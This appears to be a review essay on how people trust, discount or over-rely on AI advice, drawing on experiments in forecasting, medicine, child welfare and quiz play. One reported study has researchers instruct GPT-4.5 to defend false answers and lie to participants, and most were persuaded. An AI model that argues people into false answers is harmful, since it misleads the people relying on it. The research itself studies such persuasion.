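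The planners adjusted the AI's forecasts in both directions, lowering those that were too high and raising those that were too low. Some may have known something the AI didn't, such as a coming strike at a supplier. Others may have noticed that its forecasts had been too high and lowered them all slightly. As with the two radiologists, the two groups couldn't be distinguished from the records. Aloysius recommends that people intervene only when they know of a special event like the strike. A planner who reacts to a bad month by adjusting every product will make many good forecasts worse.

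Rebuilding trust takes visible successes, and people may give an AI little credit for them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 157 lay participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser. Sometimes the adviser missed that a course was invalid. Depending on the condition, an AI caught the mistake automatically, the adviser asked the AI to check, or the adviser found the mistake by consulting a rule book. Every participant got a valid schedule in the end.

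Participants trusted the adviser less after the mistake and were less willing to use that adviser again. But they trusted an AI that had just caught an error no more than one that had found nothing to correct. This AI was never wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to AI mistakes. Each person also had only one session, and the experiment measured trust in the AI, not reliance on it. Still, the result counts somewhat against the idea that good advice steadily reduces doubt, because a success can raise people's trust in the AI only if they credit the AI for it.

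### How far the doubt spreads

People who rely less on an AI after seeing it make a mistake can be as undiscriminating as people who accept its advice uncritically. Suppose an adviser is right 95% of the time, and someone accepts 80% of its answers, whether right or wrong. After seeing a mistake, they accept only 30%, still without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Over the next 1,000 cases, they accept 15 wrong answers instead of 40, but only 285 right answers instead of 760. They avoid 25 errors but reject 475 correct answers they would otherwise have accepted.

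Dietvorst's participants faced an all-or-nothing choice, so they could not have done better. To test whether people extend their doubt from one kind of case to another unprompted, a researcher has to show them errors on the first kind and then observe what they do on the second. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) came close to this with 300 participants, half of whom classified shapes while the other half classified animals.

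Some of the pictures were easy, such as a rectangle or a cat. Others showed shapes the researchers had invented, or obscure animals such as the kakapo. An AI named each picture, and participants recorded whether they thought it was right. They got no feedback, so they could judge the AI only on the familiar pictures. The AI was accurate at first, then made errors for a while, such as calling a rectangle a circle, and then became accurate again.

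During the bad phase, participants also agreed with the AI less often about the unfamiliar pictures. They had no evidence about any particular kakapo, but they had seen that the AI couldn't tell a rectangle from a circle. Trusting it less on the unfamiliar pictures is reasonable if its skill on the two kinds of picture is correlated. If it isn't, people will reject good answers because of irrelevant mistakes. Pareek and colleagues point out that the same shortcut can produce unwarranted trust when the AI is good at the easy cases and bad at the hard ones.

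The design also suggests that blanket doubt should be weakest where people can check the answers themselves. Anyone can see that a rectangle is not a circle, so participants could judge each answer about a familiar picture on its merits. They needed the AI's record only when they didn't know enough to judge. Specialists know far more about their own cases than these participants knew about parrots, so their doubt could be more precise. Kim and colleagues cite 2023 research consistent with this, in which users had no fixed level of trust in an AI and accepted or rejected particular outputs after verifying them.

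The planners' corrections also suggest this, since the planners distinguished forecasts that were too high from those that were too low. But these results don't quite establish that people confine their doubt to similar cases. Stronger evidence would be an AI that made mistakes only about birds, say, and users who still trusted it about mammals. On the present evidence, doubt spreads at least to cases that people can't judge for themselves, and it is too early to say that it spreads everywhere.

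### How quickly trust comes back

Trust recovered in less than ten rounds in the flood experiment, where the AI made a single error and then gave good advice, and people saw the true level each time. Trust recovered less fully for the shapes and animals. It rose when the AI became accurate again without commenting on its bad phase, but did not return to its original level. The timing of mistakes may also matter. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a summary of a research project, reports that early mistakes reduce trust in an AI more than late ones, even if it performs accurately afterwards.

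Pareek and colleagues also tested whether a message could speed the recovery of trust. Before the final phase, some participants read an apology from the AI, a promise to do better or a denial of responsibility. Others read that developers had updated the underlying model. Although the AI was equally accurate for all participants from then on, those who read about the update trusted it most, and their trust rose above its level before the errors. The apology was the next most effective, followed by the promise, no message and the denial.

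People who judge an AI tool by its reputation disregard its old mistakes once it is updated. Commercial AI systems are updated often, so a specialist may repeatedly disregard a tool's past mistakes without learning whether its faults have been fixed. One way to check would be to run the new version on a scan that the old one misread.

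## Experiments: what repeated advice does to reliance, with and without feedback

The flood experiment ended before participants could receive a second bad forecast. Testing for the flip to uncritical acceptance requires a run of good advice followed by a persuasive mistake. Jones and colleagues combined the two in four experiments in which a chatbot argued with people about questions of science and logic.

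### Four right answers, then a wrong one

Participants first answered 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in every answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe takes a rock out of the boat and puts it in the pool. (It falls, and only 19% of people in a trial run got this right.)

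Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and gave a final answer. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations it built a track record, defending the right answer every time for some participants, half the time for others and never for the rest. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the answer it defended was right for about half of the participants.

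In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, 95% of participants with the always-right adviser switched to its answer, compared with 80% of those with the half-right adviser and 61% of those with the always-wrong adviser.

The adviser with the perfect record persuaded 23 of the 24 students for whom it was now defending a false answer, and 15 of the 16 for whom it was defending the true one (counts calculated from the reported percentages). The false acceptance rate was therefore 0.96 and the true acceptance rate 0.94, so selectivity was about zero, which indicates uncritical acceptance. But these groups were small, and the students' real selectivity could be somewhat higher. The half-right adviser persuaded participants in 20 of 23 cases when it was right and 15 of 21 when it was wrong. Its participants may have been a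 little more careful, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

A bad record didn't make people selective either. Measured by shifts in confidence, true arguments had less of an advantage over false ones after an always-wrong record than after either of the better records. The researchers interpret this cautiously because true arguments had no advantage overall. Still, one would expect this result if people judge by the record, since an adviser that has been wrong four times out of four gives them a reason to avoid whatever answer it supports, even when its argument is sound.

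### How easy the last question was to sway

Some students would have changed their answers without any argument. A person who is certain of an answer will give it again, while a person with no confidence at all is guessing and would pick the other answer half the time. The researchers therefore put the chance of a spontaneous switch at

chance baseline = (1 − c) ÷ 2

where c is the person's confidence before the conversation, from 0 to 1. Average confidence on the last question was 0.21, so the baseline was about 40%.

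Confidence was that low because the researchers picked the question each student was least sure of, from among either their right answers or their wrong ones, to make any effect of the record easy to see. The 95% therefore describes people who had almost no opinion of their own. The always-wrong adviser's 61% was only 21 points above the baseline, though this was still more than chance would explain.

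Students who had seen the always-wrong adviser rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right adviser. Most of them took its advice despite their low trust in it, probably because they had so little else to go on. They thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely explanations for its wrong advice, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead them.

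### When nobody says who was right

Experiment 2 used the same procedure with 128 other students but never told them the correct answers. The three advisers now did about equally well on the last question, at 90%, 88% and 89%, so the students did not penalize the always-wrong adviser for four wrong answers in a row.

These students took part at a different time from those in Experiment 1, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Experiment 3 therefore randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Its last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), which made students much harder to sway. The adviser always defended the false answer, and the chance baseline fell to about 3%.

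The table shows the share of people who switched to the chatbot's answer on the last question. Experiment 4 used a newer model. For Experiments 2 and 4, the baseline is the formula applied to average confidence.

| Experiment | Last question | Feedback | Always right | Half right | Always wrong | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Least sure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| 2 | Least sure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% | 39% |
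| 3 | Sure of, and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% | 3% |
| 3 | Sure of, and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% | 3% |
| 4 | Sure of | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested | 5% |

With feedback, when the adviser had always been right, two thirds of the students gave up a correct answer they had been sure of, compared with about a fifth when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the always-right adviser persuaded 38% and the always-wrong one 48%. That gap could easily be chance, so the adviser's record made no detectable difference.

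The students may have been less resistant than these figures imply, because GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned the false answer it was supposed to defend. This happened in 8.1% of the conversations in Experiment 3, mostly on the last question, and GPT-4.5 rarely persuaded anyone in those conversations.

Some students in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a line stating the chatbot's answer. These hints persuaded 17% on the last question, compared with 42% for conversations. With feedback, a good record also raised the hints' success, from 6% to 25%. The chatbot's record and its arguments seem to contribute separately to persuasion, so a specialist may be able to resist either a tool's reputation or a fluent explanation alone, but give way to both together.

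### Noticing an error without blaming the adviser

Students without feedback could partly tell false claims from true ones. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, which also covered questions they were sure about, they gave way to the adviser in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. This supports the idea of an automatic check in *Epistemic Vigilance*. The bare hints showed no such difference (25% when right and 32% when wrong), so the students seem to have needed an argument they could find fault with.

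But students who had just resisted several false arguments were as easy to persuade on the last question as those who had heard only true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. So people may not trust an adviser less after an error they only half notice.

Resistance also depended on how confident people were. Across all four experiments, a chatbot was only an estimated 1 percentage point or so more persuasive when defending a true answer than a false one if people were 50% confident, but about 17 points more persuasive if they were 90% confident. Specialists are often confident, so they should do better than these students on cases they know well. But they are more likely to ask for help with hard cases, where they are less sure and, by this estimate, almost as easily persuaded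 of a false answer as a true one.

Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start but were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about professionals. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking resisted somewhat better.

Outside the laboratory, people often don't find out whether an AI's advice was correct. A radiologist who follows a tool's advice and sends a patient home may hear nothing more unless a cancer appears years later, perhaps at another hospital. Explanations from the tool may not make up for the missing feedback. Biswas and colleagues cite *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) as evidence that learning the outcome can affect people's trust more than being able to interpret the model.

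### Do streaks build trust?

Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance starts high and mainly falls, which is a problem for premise 2. In Experiment 1, participants sided with the half-right adviser in 77% of disagreements in the first conversation but 54% in the fourth. For the always-wrong adviser, the rate fell from 56% to 35%. In Experiment 2, where participants never learned the answers, these rates did not change systematically.

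The always-right adviser in Experiment 1 doesn't fit this conclusion so well, since its share rose from 80% to 95% over the four conversations. That 15-point rise is smaller than the 23-point fall, but the share could have risen by at most 20 points.

Experiment 4 was designed to test whether an adviser's good record increases reliance on its advice. The participants were American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37. Some were advised by GPT-5 and others by another participant, and all received feedback. GPT-5's answer prevailed in 83% of disagreements in the first conversations. In the last conversations, it prevailed in 90% when GPT-5's record was perfect, but the increase was not statistically significant.

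The researchers point out that this comparison understates the effect of the streak. The adviser was right in about 80% of the first disagreements but only half of the last ones, and people who are confident and correct are harder to persuade of a false answer. A better baseline is the first conversation with the half-right adviser, which was equally likely to be right or wrong. GPT-5 won 74% of those disagreements. Compared with that, a perfect record appears to add 16 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. A different correction uses all the first disagreements and adjusts for whether the adviser was right. With that correction, the result falls just short of significance.

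In Experiment 3, two groups of students were given the same kind of last question after advice from an adviser that had always been right. Of the students who had received feedback, 67% switched to the false answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. The groups in this experiment had between 39 and 61 members, and even with 39 in each, a gap of 29 points would be more than twice its standard error. This comparison was picked out of several, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that people can gain trust in an adviser when feedback confirms four times that it was right.

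The evidence therefore suggests that streaks of correct advice increase reliance when people learn that the advice was right, and that most participants already trusted the chatbot too much for the effect to show clearly. None of these experiments recruited people who start out rejecting most AI advice, so they can't show whether four confirmed successes would raise a sceptic's reliance from 20% to 35%, to 95%, or not at all.

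Human advisers with a perfect record gained almost no influence in Experiment 4, winning 50% of disagreements at the start and 51% at the end. One explanation is that people expect machines to behave consistently, so they treat a machine's record as a better guide to its future answers than a person's. Another is that the human advisers, whose answers the researchers had assigned, often defended correct answers with bad reasons. One told a participant that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. Feedback that the answer was right may not have overcome the bad impression the explanation made.

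The AI in the course-planning experiment gained less from its successes, perhaps because participants only watched it correct somebody else. In this experiment, participants argued with GPT-5 and then found out that they had been wrong. That may be a more memorable way to learn that an adviser is good, and it resembles the sceptical radiologist's experience when his tool caught two things he had missed.

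Five short conversations give people little experience with an AI's advice. *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) used a longer series, in which participants estimated the jail time for 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The AI was accurate or inaccurate, and its explanations were human-like or abstract. Both trust and reliance were higher with the accurate AI. *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023) also tested accuracy and explanation style in a repeated legal task. Comparing an accurate AI with an inaccurate one can show that accuracy matters, but the difference could arise because people come to trust and rely on the accurate AI more or the inaccurate one less.

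### Beliefs that stay put and then jump

Biswas and colleagues examined how closely people's stated beliefs follow the updating rule. They used data from 240 participants who worked with an AI on ten grammar tasks, ten travel-planning tasks and ten questions about images. After each task, participants saw whether the AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected it to be correct in future.

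Of the 7,200 reports, 67.3% were identical to the one before. Across all reports, the slope against the rule was 0.494, so reports moved about half a point for every point the rule prescribed. Among the reports that changed, the slope was 0.949, close to the full change the rule prescribed.

An average of small steps can hide a few large jumps. Suppose the rule calls for adding 2 points after each of ten successes. One person adds 1 point every time, while another leaves the slider alone nine times and then adds 10 points at once. Both have added half of what the rule calls for, and their average change per task is the same. The second pattern is common in the data. Fewer than a third of the reports changed, but about 72% of those changes were at least five points.

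If beliefs do jump like this, a person who had ignored nine successes could cross the threshold for accepting advice after the tenth. The sudden change would then come from both the belief and the yes-or-no decision. However, people were somewhat more likely to change their reports after an AI's error than after an equally surprising success, which fits the finding that people lose trust more readily than they gain it. They also changed their reports more often during the first three tasks of each kind (36% to 37% of the time) than later (about 29% to 33%).

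Biswas and colleagues warn that a person's reported estimate can stay the same while their belief changes, because people round their answers, ignore changes that seem too small to report, or get tired of moving a slider. The radiologist who started at 50% with S = 10 would have an estimate of 67% after five successes, 74% after nine and 75% after ten. If he rounded to the nearest ten, he would report 70 after every success from the fifth to the ninth, then 80 after the tenth, when his belief had risen by just over one point.

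The slope of 0.949 also leaves out every report that didn't move, so it doesn't show that people follow the rule when they pay attention. Still, rounding and tiredness may not explain every unchanged report. Participants who never changed their report in 30 tasks started about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy, much like everyone else, and ended about as far away, while the others narrowed their error to 21 points. A researcher could test whether an unchanged report hides a change of mind by checking whether the person's acceptance of advice changes while the report stays the same.

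### Judging a model by whether it agrees

When people can't find out whether an AI is right, they can still see whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether this agreement affects reliance. Participants recruited online read profiles of people who had met at speed-dating events and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They made their own prediction, saw a model's, and then gave a final answer.

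In the first experiment, 301 participants worked through 20 cases that most people feel confident about. Each participant used one of three models. All three were correct 70% of the time, but they agreed with most people's answers in 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases. Participants received no feedback. They then worked through 10 harder cases, for which all three models gave identical advice. Participants who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer more often than those who had seen the least. Switching rose with agreement both when the model was right and when it was wrong.

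Someone who is usually correct can reasonably judge a model by how often it agrees with them, but they will overrate a model that makes the same mistakes they do. For example, if a specialist is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, a model that shares all her errors is also right in 90% and always agrees with her, so it can never correct her. A model that is right in 95% of cases, with errors unrelated to hers, agrees with her in only 86%. If she judges the models by agreement, she will prefer the less accurate one.

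This may explain why the adviser's record made no difference in the experiments without feedback. Jones and colleagues had the adviser agree with each participant in exactly two of the first four conversations, whatever its record, and picked questions so that participants were wrong about half of them. Agreement therefore didn't show how good the adviser was. In ordinary work, agreement varies, so specialists could come to trust a tool over many months without learning how its cases turned out. A sceptic might disagree with the tool less each year and take this as proof that it had improved, when he had begun to share its mistakes.

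In a second experiment with 466 participants, Lu and Yin announced after the first 20 cases that the model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. Participants relied more on the model with the higher score, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect of its own. The score was still a shortcut, but a better one than agreement because it was at least based on accuracy.

A third experiment varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. The analysis covered 308 participants who had seen similar amounts of agreement. Disagreeing with the model on a case they felt sure about reduced their later reliance only if they had also felt sure about most of the cases where they agreed. Lu and Yin suggest that people look out for obvious mistakes, judging by what they think they know, and are more impressed by a model that gets the clear cases right. If so,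 people check the model against the answers they feel sure of. Those answers are more often right for an expert than for a novice, but both will judge a correct model to be wrong when they are sure of something false.

### Long runs and missed failures

None of these experiments ran long enough to resemble a department's daily use of a tool. Older automation studies come closer because participants watched a machine for extended periods and had to catch its failures. These studies measured how well people did this, so they bear directly on premise 3, which concerns what happens to checking.

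In an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, volunteers worked on a simulated flight task for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel themselves while an automated system monitored the engine, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. When the system's reliability alternated between high and low, they caught 82% of its failures. When its reliability stayed constant, they caught only 33%. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, volunteers whose only task was to watch the engine monitored it well.

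People thus became less watchful within a single session because the machine was steady, as learned carelessness predicts. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) later found that people monitored an automated system less well when it was more reliable. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, complacency also affects experts, and practice alone doesn't overcome it.

However, some of the lost vigilance that looks like growing trust in a machine may be ordinary fatigue. In a 1996 study by Molloy and Parasuraman, the automation failed once in a 30-minute session. Among people doing all three flight tasks, more caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Detection declined in the same way among people doing a simple watching task, who had no complex system to trust.

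Rarity alone can make people more likely to miss what they are looking for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. In 1,000 images, that would be 35 missed tools when tools were common and 3 when they were rare. People would miss fewer tools in total when tools were rare, but each tool would be about four times as likely to be missed.

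The searchers had no adviser, so they could not have become less skeptical of one. If people look for errors in AI advice in the same way, a specialist will catch a smaller share of those errors as her tool improves, even if her opinion of the tool never changes.

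## Whether experts reject wrong advice more often than right advice

Most volunteers in these experiments probably had no settled doubts about machines that they could lose. Experts may have more doubts, and according to premise 1, many of those doubts apply to AI advice whether it is right or wrong.

### Security professionals who took little advice from anyone

In Experiment 4 of *Algorithm appreciation*, 70 American national security professionals and 301 online workers answered four questions, saw advice, and then revised their answers. Most of the professionals were government employees or contractors. They made forecasts at work more often than the online workers did, averaging 3.7 compared with 2.3 on a scale from 1 ("barely ever") to 7 ("multiple times a day").

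One question asked how much a person in a photograph weighed. The others asked for the probability of three events:

- Tesla delivering more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016
- a North American country, the EU or an EU member imposing sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016
- the United Kingdom formally starting to leave the EU before July 2017

Everyone saw the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

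| Question | Advice | What happened | Error score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's weight | 163 lb | 164 lb | Not scored |
| Tesla | 20% | No (76,230 cars) | 0.08 |
| Cyber sanctions | 12% | Yes, on 29 December 2016 | 1.55 |
| Leaving the EU | 54% | Yes, on 29 March 2017 | 0.42 |

The error score is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. It is 0 for a perfect forecast, 0.5 for a forecast of 50%, and 2 for a forecast that was certain and wrong.

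The online workers gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than the 0.3 or so that is typical in research on advice. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice came from people, but the online workers were more accurate when it came from an algorithm. The researchers attribute this difference to the professionals' heavy discounting.

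However, the professionals discounted human advice too, so the experiment doesn't show that they objected to algorithms in particular. The researchers cite a similar result from law, in which experienced attorneys gave advice less weight than law students did when estimating verdicts. Experts may discount advice because they trust their own judgement, sometimes with good reason.

The loss in accuracy is also hard to estimate. The three probability forecasts had an average error score of 0.68, so someone who adopted all of them would have done worse than someone who answered 50% every time. Moving towards them could still have helped people whose first forecasts were worse. But the two groups may have started from different forecasts, and comparing their final scores mixes any such difference with the effect of the advice.

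The low average weight also doesn't show that the professionals discounted all the advice alike. Only the cyber forecast was far off, and it concerned the subject closest to their work. If they gave it less weight than the others, they may have seen that it was too low, or just felt more confident about that subject. The sanctions came two days before the deadline, so a careful expert could have examined the 12% forecast and found it reasonable.

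### What a constant weight costs

Suppose a demand planner is a blanket discounter who always settles halfway between her own forecast and the computer's. In nine ordinary weeks, the computer's forecast is 4 units too high and hers is 12 too high, so her final figure is 8 too high. In the tenth week, she knows about a strike that isn't in the computer's data. The computer's forecast is 40 too high and hers is 10 too high, so her final figure is 25 too high.

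Her errors over the ten weeks total 97 units. She relied too little on the computer in the ordinary weeks and too much in the week of the strike. Had she adopted its forecast in the nine ordinary weeks and kept her own in the strike week, her errors would have totalled 46. Her average weight on its advice would have been 0.9 instead of 0.5, even though she would have given no weight to its one really bad forecast.

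If she has to use one weight for all ten weeks, her best choice is 1, which means adopting every forecast and reduces her total error to 76. A blanket discounter who learns from her results could therefore move steadily towards full acceptance and improve as she does so, but have no protection left when the next strike comes.

A researcher can test whether people put a constant weight on an algorithm's advice by giving them useful private information in some cases and not in others. If people are selective, they should put less weight on the advice when they have information the algorithm lacks. In the security experiment, the researchers didn't control what the professionals knew, so we can't tell from their average weight whether they were selective.

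### How much people rely on an AI, and when

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two ways of losing accuracy. A person can follow an AI too often or too rarely overall, or follow it the right number of times but in the wrong cases. They define *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They count only disagreements because, when the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI.

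The framework compares four scores:

- B is the person's actual score.
- R is the score of an ideal decision maker who makes the best use of the information available in each case.
- Rm is the best score an ideal decision maker could get at the person's own reliance level.
- R0 is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better.

The two losses are then

reliance loss = (R − Rm) ÷ (R − R0)

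discrimination loss = (Rm − B) ÷ (R − R0)

Suppose a radiologist and a tool disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one is right each time. The tool is right in 72 of the 80 cases involving adults, but only 4 of the 20 involving children. Always following the tool gives 76 right answers, so R0 is 76. Following it for adults and overruling it for children gives 88, so R is 88.

A radiologist who pays no attention to the patient's age, and accepts a fixed share of the tool's answers at random, would get these results on average:

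| Share accepted | Right answers (B) | Best possible at that share (Rm) | Lost through the reliance level (R − Rm) | Lost through poor discrimination (Rm − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34.4 | 40 | 48 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 50 | 64 | 24 | 14 |
| 80% | 65.6 | 88 | 0 | 22.4 |
| 100% | 76 | 76 | 12 | 0 |

At 20% reliance, nearly all of his loss comes from relying too little on the tool, and a hospital that saw this might reasonably encourage him to trust it more. At 80%, he relies on it as often as the ideal decision maker does but gets 22.4 fewer cases right. He can't tell good advice from bad at either rate, but this adds little to his loss when he rejects almost all the advice.

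When he accepts 100% of the advice, the discrimination loss disappears, even though he hasn't learned to tell right advice from wrong. He is no longer choosing which advice to accept, so the framework counts all 12 lost answers as over-reliance. A low discrimination loss is therefore reassuring only if the person also rejects a fair amount of advice.

Even the ideal decision maker accepts 8 of the tool's 24 wrong answers, because she follows it for every adult and can't tell from the information she has which answers are wrong. Comparing people with her is fairer than using the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which requires them to accept all correct advice and reject all wrong advice. Guo and colleagues add that the usual definition can produce contradictions. When a team does worse than its AI alone, it seems to have relied on the AI too little, but researchers who count the team's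 mistakes often find that most came from accepting wrong advice.

The two losses may need different remedies. Someone who misjudges the AI's overall accuracy may only need to see its test results, while someone who knows its accuracy but ignores the details of the case may need a stronger incentive to look at them, or a better display of the information. Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three well-known experiments and found sources of loss in each that were missing from the original interpretations.

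### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how experienced staff respond to faulty advice at work. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the county's child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide whether to send a report of possible abuse or neglect for investigation. The workers hear the caller's account and can look up hundreds of pieces of information about the family. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has condensed that information into a risk score from 1 to 20.

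The score estimates how likely a child is to enter care or to be the subject of another call. If the part that predicts entry into care reaches 18, the system labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to turn it away.

For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could score a family with a long history of referrals as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one the worker saw. Most were identical or very close, but some errors were large enough to change whether the mandatory label appeared.

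Workers followed the tool less often when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. If blanket discounting meant accepting the same share of all scores at random, it would not predict both results.

But a more realistic blanket discounter could reject wrong advice more often than right advice. Suppose a worker forms her own view from the call and the records, then lets every score shift that view slightly. A correct score usually agrees with what she has already learned about the family, while a faulty one more often conflicts with it. She will therefore overrule faulty scores more often, even if she doesn't suspect they are faulty. This protects children as long as she gives the scores little weight. If she gave them more weight because of a good track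 record, she would follow more of the faulty ones.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) emphasizes that the workers could see the correct information in the county's data systems, so a worker who noticed that a family's history didn't fit its score could find out why. Without that access, the worker would have had to rely on the call.

"Wrong" also has a narrow meaning in these results. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have produced with correct data, so a score that counted as correct could still be mistaken about a particular child. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that risk is only one factor in the decision. A worker may trust the score completely and still turn a case away because another investigation has just finished.

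Experts can also reject errors in one direction more often than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. If they had been checking the calculations, they should have caught both kinds of error.

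### Clinicians who disagreed with an AI

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* compares clinicians' diagnoses before and after they saw an AI's, across 1,300 assessments by otology professors and by senior and junior residents. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of those and were right 379 times. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right 33 times.

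The counts don't show how often the AI was right in the 71 rejections that ended in a wrong diagnosis, but they do put limits on how selective the clinicians were. If the AI was right in all 71, clinicians accepted 379 of its 450 correct diagnoses (84%) and 16 of its 49 wrong ones (33%). If it was wrong in all 71, they accepted 100% of its correct diagnoses and 13% of its wrong ones. Selectivity, the difference between the two acceptance rates, was therefore at least 0.51. Blanket discounting or uncritical acceptance would have put it near zero.

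That is strong evidence that clinicians resisted the AI's advice selectively, but not that they checked it, since some may have been sure of a correct first diagnosis. Even so, clinicians changed 13 initially correct diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's to incorrect ones, or between 28% and 41% of such cases.

The professors rejected the AI's diagnosis in 34% of disagreements, compared with 16% for senior residents and 20% for junior residents. They were right in 11 of 26 rejections (42%), compared with 14 of 30 (47%) for senior residents, though one might expect a higher rate if their extra doubt had been a response to the AI's errors. The professors may therefore have had some blanket doubt about the AI as well as real skill, but the numbers are small and they probably disagreed with the AI about different images than the residents did.

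Another study, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, found that examiners assessing Barrett's oesophagus disregarded correct AI advice in 15.95% of their decisions. It didn't measure how often they rejected wrong advice, so it can't show whether they resisted right and wrong advice alike.

The ear AI gave a diagnosis that clinicians could compare with an image, and its output included no arguments for its mistakes. ChatGPT's output did include such arguments in a trial that NEJM Clinician describes, where researchers planted errors in its suggestions to physicians.

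### Quiz experts with two AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed experts who received explanations as well as answers. They ran two quiz tournaments with 16 AI systems and 23 experienced players, some of whom had appeared on national game shows. Before each round, teams chose two AIs as teammates. The questions deliberately included some that were hard for people and others that were hard for AIs.

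For some questions, players and AIs raced to answer while a moderator read the clues. If an AI interrupted with a wrong answer, its team could lose points and be shut out of the question. In one case, an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence after a clue about a large-headed man with a multi-coloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

Muting resembles blanket doubt because the team has to decide before it knows how the AI will answer. But the players muted somewhat selectively. An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether they would mute it, and they muted up to 30% more on subjects that are difficult for AIs, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much and missed correct answers its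 AIs would have given.

Teams could mute an AI for interrupting too early and still consult it on bonus questions, when there was time to read its reasoning. On these questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave the answer that counted.

Over 1,440 decisions of this kind, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, while AIs misled them 1.7% of the time. These low figures are hard to reconcile with heavy blanket discounting. But they don't directly measure how often teams accepted right and wrong advice, because each team had two AI advisers. A team may have rejected one AI's wrong answer because the other gave the right one.

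When one of the two AI advisers agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take up the other adviser's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Stronger teams were particularly prone to this, which Gor and colleagues attribute to overconfidence in their first judgement. Lu and Yin's participants also relied on agreement, in their case to judge a model they couldn't check.

AI explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players' trust depended on features such as quotations and surface similarity to the question, rather than on those that predicted a correct answer, such as coherent reasoning and an understanding of what the question asked. So experts can read an explanation and still judge it by its style. When players and AIs disagreed, using the AIs' confidence scores to decide who was right worked little better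 than chance.

Practice seems to have helped, since errors fell from 28% to 18% over the bonus rounds. These players had also chosen to enter a contest about working with AI, so they were probably less sceptical than professionals whose employers had installed a tool without asking them.

### Whether experts still discount AI advice

Like the flood experiment, some studies of experts keep the advice the same and change only its label. *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?* describes one in which 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine doctors were given accurate or inaccurate advice while diagnosing chest X-rays. Some of them distrusted a second opinion when it came from an AI. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that experts rated AI answers to medical questions higher when they didn't know the source. Since the content was the same, it can't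 have caused this part of the experts' doubt.

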